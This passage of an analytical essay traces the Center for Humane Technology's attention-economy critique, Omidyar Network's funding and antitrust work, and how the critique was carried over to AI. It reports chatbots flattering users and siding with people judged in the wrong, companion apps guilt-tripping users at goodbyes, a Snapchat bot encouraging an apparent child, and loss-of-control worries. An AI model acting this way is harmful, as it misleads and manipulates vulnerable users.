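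CHT widened its case over the next two years. In April 2019, Axios reported, Harris told about 300 people in San Francisco that the industry had to stop "downgrading humanity". He meant that technology was shortening attention spans, pushing people towards extreme views and making common ground harder to find. CHT also came to make demands on antitrust and platform liability that governments, rather than designers, would have to meet.

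Harris reached his largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's documentary drama, which Netflix released in September 2020 and 38 million households watched within four weeks. The film gives plenty of attention to the business model, with Harris explaining that platforms pursue engagement, growth and advertising revenue together. During the end credits, though, the interviewees mostly offer personal advice that Tarnoff and Weigel could have cited as evidence, such as turning off notifications, ignoring YouTube's recommendations and setting household rules for phones.

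### From design to market power

Omidyar Network had by then moved closer to the critics. In *Unchecked Power*, published in February 2020, it traced all seven harms, including addiction, to the unchecked power of the dominant platforms. It called for strict privacy law, antitrust action, taxes on harmful revenue models and rules that would let rival services connect to the big ones. It was already funding the Open Markets Institute, Public Knowledge and an antitrust project at Yale. It did not go as far as Tarnoff and Weigel, who wanted to take digital infrastructure out of private hands.

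Four months later the firm published a legal argument by Scott Morton and Dinielli (2020), *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook*. Fiona Scott Morton is a Yale economist and former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and David Dinielli was a senior adviser at Omidyar Network. They relied on evidence gathered by Britain's competition regulator and assumed that the American facts were similar.

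On their account, Facebook first won users from rivals such as MySpace by promising not to harvest their data, then quietly began harvesting it. A social network becomes more valuable to people as more of their friends join, so past a certain point the market "tips" and nearly everyone ends up on the same network. Facebook then protected its position by buying potential rivals, including Instagram and WhatsApp, and by cutting off outside apps that became a threat. Its sites accounted for 75 per cent of the time people spent on social networks, and no rival in the previous decade had passed 5 per cent of the market. Users paid no money, but they gave up their attention and data, and without competition they got a worse service.

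The paper drew a rebuttal in Competition Policy International. *An Analysis of the "Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook"* concludes that the paper's facts about market power and barriers to entry are equally consistent with lively competition through innovation, and that the paper omits facts that count against a monopoly.

This theory partly conflicts with Harris's. He blames competition for attention, while Scott Morton and Dinielli blame the lack of competition. They write that the business model of social media "per se need not harm consumer welfare", whereas Harris considers that model the root problem. Both could be partly right, since Facebook can have no serious rival among social networks and still compete with television, games and sleep for people's time. But they disagree about what would happen if Facebook had more rivals. New networks might attract users with a calmer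 or more private product, as Facebook once did, or with one that is harder to stop using.

Omidyar Network warned in *Unchecked Power* that breaking up the social networks without a strict privacy law might start a "race to the bottom", because more competitors would have even greater incentives to drive engagement. Here the attention critique, or something very like it, affected the firm's view of which remedies would work, a more substantial role than being listed among the harms.

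The same is true of its work on children. In the 2022 paper, Omidyar Network praised California's Age-Appropriate Design bill, which would require companies to ask what they would do differently if they knew the user was a child. The question is similar to the discussion questions in Ethical OS, which companies can skip. According to its grants list, Omidyar Network approved $550,000 in May 2023 for the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. Accountable Tech, an American group that campaigns for tighter rules on platforms, received two grants totaling $350,000 that autumn.

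The largest grant listed for that year was $7.5 million in March for Reset, which works on the threat that digital platforms pose to democracy. Reset was a project of Luminate, which Omidyar Network had spun off in 2018. The grant was nearly five times the total that CHT reportedly received from Omidyar Network. The list does not give the purpose of any of these grants, so it does not show how much of the money went to work on persuasive design.

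The critique remained part of Omidyar Network's work on regulation, especially for children, but it was no longer the firm's main explanation of what was wrong with technology. The firm's responsible technology page from about 2024 has sections on the power of big tech, disinformation on private messaging services, the data economy, alternative technology companies and young people's activism, but none on attention or addiction.

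## How the argument was carried over to AI

In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris said CHT moved from social media to AI because he and co-founder Aza Raskin got calls in January 2023 from people who worked at AI companies and were worried about them. Harris and Raskin presented a talk called "The AI Dilemma" shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. By 11 May the talk had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube.

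### The talk

According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. The software behind a feed is a simple AI that predicts which video will keep a person scrolling. Raskin called this "curation AI" and called the new systems, which write text and make images, "creation AI". The new systems were the second contact, and Harris wanted society to act before society came to depend on them as it had on social media.

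Raskin and Harris made two arguments about AI that are easy to confuse. One is that a technology that confers power starts a race, which ends badly unless the competitors coordinate. Harris had said the same about the competition for attention. In the AI version, a company that tests its model for longer loses customers if its competitors don't do the same. As evidence, they pointed to how quickly AI products were spreading. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years, and Snapchat had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' chat lists. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a child about to turn 13 who was going away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot was encouraging and gave no warning about the man.

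The other argument is about attachment. Raskin predicted that the race for attention would become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot was closest to a person. Harris's example was Replika, which makes AI companions, chatbots designed or used for friendship, emotional support or romance.

Either argument can be right without the other. A company can release a coding tool too early without anyone growing fond of it, and a companion app with no rivals could still profit from lonely users. The remedies differ too. Social media companies compete for users' time, and the loss of that time is part of the alleged harm. In the race to deploy AI, the harm comes from haste, so requiring every company to test for longer could help without changing how any of them earns money. Harris and Raskin asked for roughly that when they called for slower public release while research continued, checks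 on who gets access to a new model, and liability for its makers.

Harris also conceded that the new AI was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". He had blamed the damage from social media on optimising for engagement, so the 2023 version of the analogy rests mostly on competition.

The comparison also rests on a strong claim about social media, the first contact with AI. Harris said it had been enough to "break humanity" through addiction, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy, but the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram found much smaller average effects. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* accused CHT of moving a panic from one technology to the next. That is a reasonable complaint about the rhetoric, but the competition argument would hold even if social media had done little harm.

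### The extinction figure

Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. He asked who would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure was an odd choice, since Raskin said the talk was not about a takeover by superhuman AI, though he called that a real concern.

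The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Each person saw a random selection of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows that only 162 answered the question Harris used. Their median answer was 10 per cent.

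Harris was right about half of those 162 people, but he mentioned only extinction, while the question asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He also left out a second group of 149, who were asked about the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind and gave a median of 5 per cent. A broader risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, and AI Impacts suggests that the difference is either noise or the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one.

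Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She objected that it presented 81 people as "half of all AI researchers", and that the survey's organisers and funders belonged to a movement already worried about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect those funders influenced the framing of the questions.

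The 2022 survey's low response rate is a more serious problem than its sample size. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on a result of 50 per cent is about 8 percentage points, and when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, 661 people answered and the median was again 10 per cent. But more than four-fifths of those contacted in 2022 did not reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. It seems fair to conclude that many machine learning researchers take the risk seriously. The comparison with aircraft engineers is much harder to defend, because the engineers have crash records and test data, while Grace herself describes the survey answers as rough estimates.

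The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) replied to objections in *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a podcast episode about five supposed myths. CHT answered the objection that slowing down would give China the lead by arguing that reckless releases in the West were helping China catch up. It also argued, against the objection that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that a dysfunctional society would be unable to realise many of those benefits.

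### How approval becomes flattery

The attachment argument has become easier to test since 2023, largely through research on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of telling them what is accurate or useful. Training on human approval can make a model sycophantic even if no one intends it.

In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

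A mild preference for flattery among users can become a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose people choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. The odds in its favour are 1.5, so the reward model scores it higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, the chatbot that scores best overall has its original odds of flattering multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. A chatbot that originally flattered half the time would then flatter about 98 per cent of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and developers can tell raters to mark flattery down.

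This resembles a feed that ranks by minutes spent, because in both cases a company selects for something it can measure and gets more of it than anyone wanted. But the measure here is people's own judgement, which Time Well Spent had recommended as the better guide.

### What the studies found

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people giving personal advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

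In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

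After a single conversation, participants reported what they intended to do, so the experiment can't show whether they apologised less or came back more often. The finding still complicates the attention critique, because these users valued the worse advice, and asking them to rate it would have aggravated the problem.

Evidence on loneliness is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper reported small differences in loneliness and dependence between these groups, but the revised version reports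 no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how much to use it, and those whose month was going badly might well have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 11 per cent longer than the 5.56 minutes for those with the neutral voice. Designing a chatbot to sound warmer may therefore increase use, though it did not produce detectable harm in this trial.

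Dedicated companion apps match Raskin's prediction more closely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with appeals to guilt, hints that they would miss something, or similar pressure, which kept people talking longer. The same review describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but this link could partly reflect who seeks out a companion. On present evidence, some companies clearly exploit attachment, but the harm to a typical user remains uncertain.

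### Where the analogy stops

A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. A chatbot subscriber pays the same each month however long the conversations last, and longer conversations raise the company's computing costs. The company wants subscribers to renew, which attachment to the chatbot can encourage, but quick, correct answers may encourage it too. If a chatbot carries advertising, the company again has a financial reason to prolong use.

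Unlike quitting social media, quitting a chatbot doesn't mean losing touch with other people, though it can still feel like losing a friend to someone who has come to see the chatbot as one. The company's own model also generates the text the user reads, so the company can't say it merely passed on somebody else's post.

The analogy fits least well when a model acts for its user, such as by writing software or booking travel. A good agent finishes the job and saves the user time, so more time spent using it is a drawback. The important questions are then whether it does what people asked and how it does it.

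In a 2025 interview published by The Singju Post, Harris described the AI behind social media as a narrow, misaligned system that "went rogue". But a ranking system that promotes infuriating videos is doing what its owner set it to do, and the owner can switch it off. Researchers who worry about loss of control have a different kind of system in mind, one that pursues goals nobody chose and that people can no longer correct. Selecting for a poor measure may produce such a system, but the attention critique doesn't explain why it would resist correction or how it could succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers have described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms.

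Misuse falls outside the critique because the victim is someone other than the user. Someone who asks a model to write an exploit for an email server, as Raskin did for the talk, gets what he wants. Competition can explain why a company releases such a model without enough safeguards, but the misuse doesn't depend on persuasive design.

### CHT in court and in public

CHT has helped bring the attachment argument to court by advising plaintiffs. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion service, and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and CHT gave her lawyers expert advice. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit along with other families' cases, so no jury decided whether the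 design had caused the death.

CHT also advised on the case that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint uses both arguments from the 2023 talk. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, and that it cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

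CHT's public work has since moved closer to the subject that Raskin set aside in 2023. He said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that a company able to automate coding is heading towards AI that improves itself, and that whoever gets there first could gain a runaway lead. Harris now compares the two races on the grounds that companies in both want dominance. He said on CHT's podcast that many AI companies are not yet profitable because they are pursuing technological dominance rather than profit.

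In March 2026 the podcast promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which both men appear, as a way to build public agreement on rules for AI while there is still time to set them. The next month Tristan Harris called for global guardrails in an interview with Sam Harris published by The Singju Post (2026). They discussed *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war that "The AI Dilemma" had also presented as a model.

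Other donors have supported this work since Omidyar Network's recorded payments ended in 2021. Porticus, the Brenninkmeijer family's philanthropy, gave $300,000 in 2023 for purposes that included "The AI Dilemma". The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave $600,000 in 2025, roughly a tenth of the $6.3 million CHT spent in 2024.

### Omidyar Network's own AI programme

In December 2023 Omidyar Network committed an initial $30 million to generative AI, about 19 times what it had reportedly given CHT in total. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), the money was meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones and to find a path between hype and hysteria. Harris, by contrast, had spent much of that year quoting a figure about extinction. In its announcement, Omidyar Network (2023) linked the programme to responsible technology, "reimagining capitalism" and cultures of belonging, and promised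 to bridge gaps between industry, civil society and policymakers, but none of these aims concerns attention or compulsive use.

Omidyar Network then invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in early 2024. Omidyar Network's Mike Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that he had called a contact at the company and asked whether it wanted a shareholder who cared about its mission (*With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*). Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations. According to ImpactAlpha, the three funders' purchases totaled $7.5 million. FTX's administrators sold most of their Anthropic shares that spring at about $30 each, so Omidyar Network's part probably cost around $1.5 million.

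Omidyar Network justifies buying a small stake in Anthropic by citing the company's reputation for transparency and the public interest. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with "The AI Dilemma". If competition punishes any company that is careful on its own, a small stake in a careful company will not change much, and the money would do more good spent on rules that bind all companies. Omidyar Network could answer that it funds both, and that a company with a good record makes such rules easier to argue for.

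Omidyar Network's largest AI commitment is through Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that it co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation and that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) says the coalition aims to ensure that people outside Silicon Valley have a stake in AI's future, and lists its fields as the arts, work, democracy, education and security. The concern is who holds power over the technology, as it was in the firm's antitrust work.

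The coalition's first large round of grants, announced in 2026, totalled more than $18 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, to work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, to work on civil rights. Partnership on AI, which also received $500,000, quotes Michele Jawando, chief executive of the Omidyar Group, as saying that the goal is "human flourishing" and not efficiency or profit. Harris could have said the same in 2013, but the statement is too general to show that the grants grew out of the attention-economy critique.
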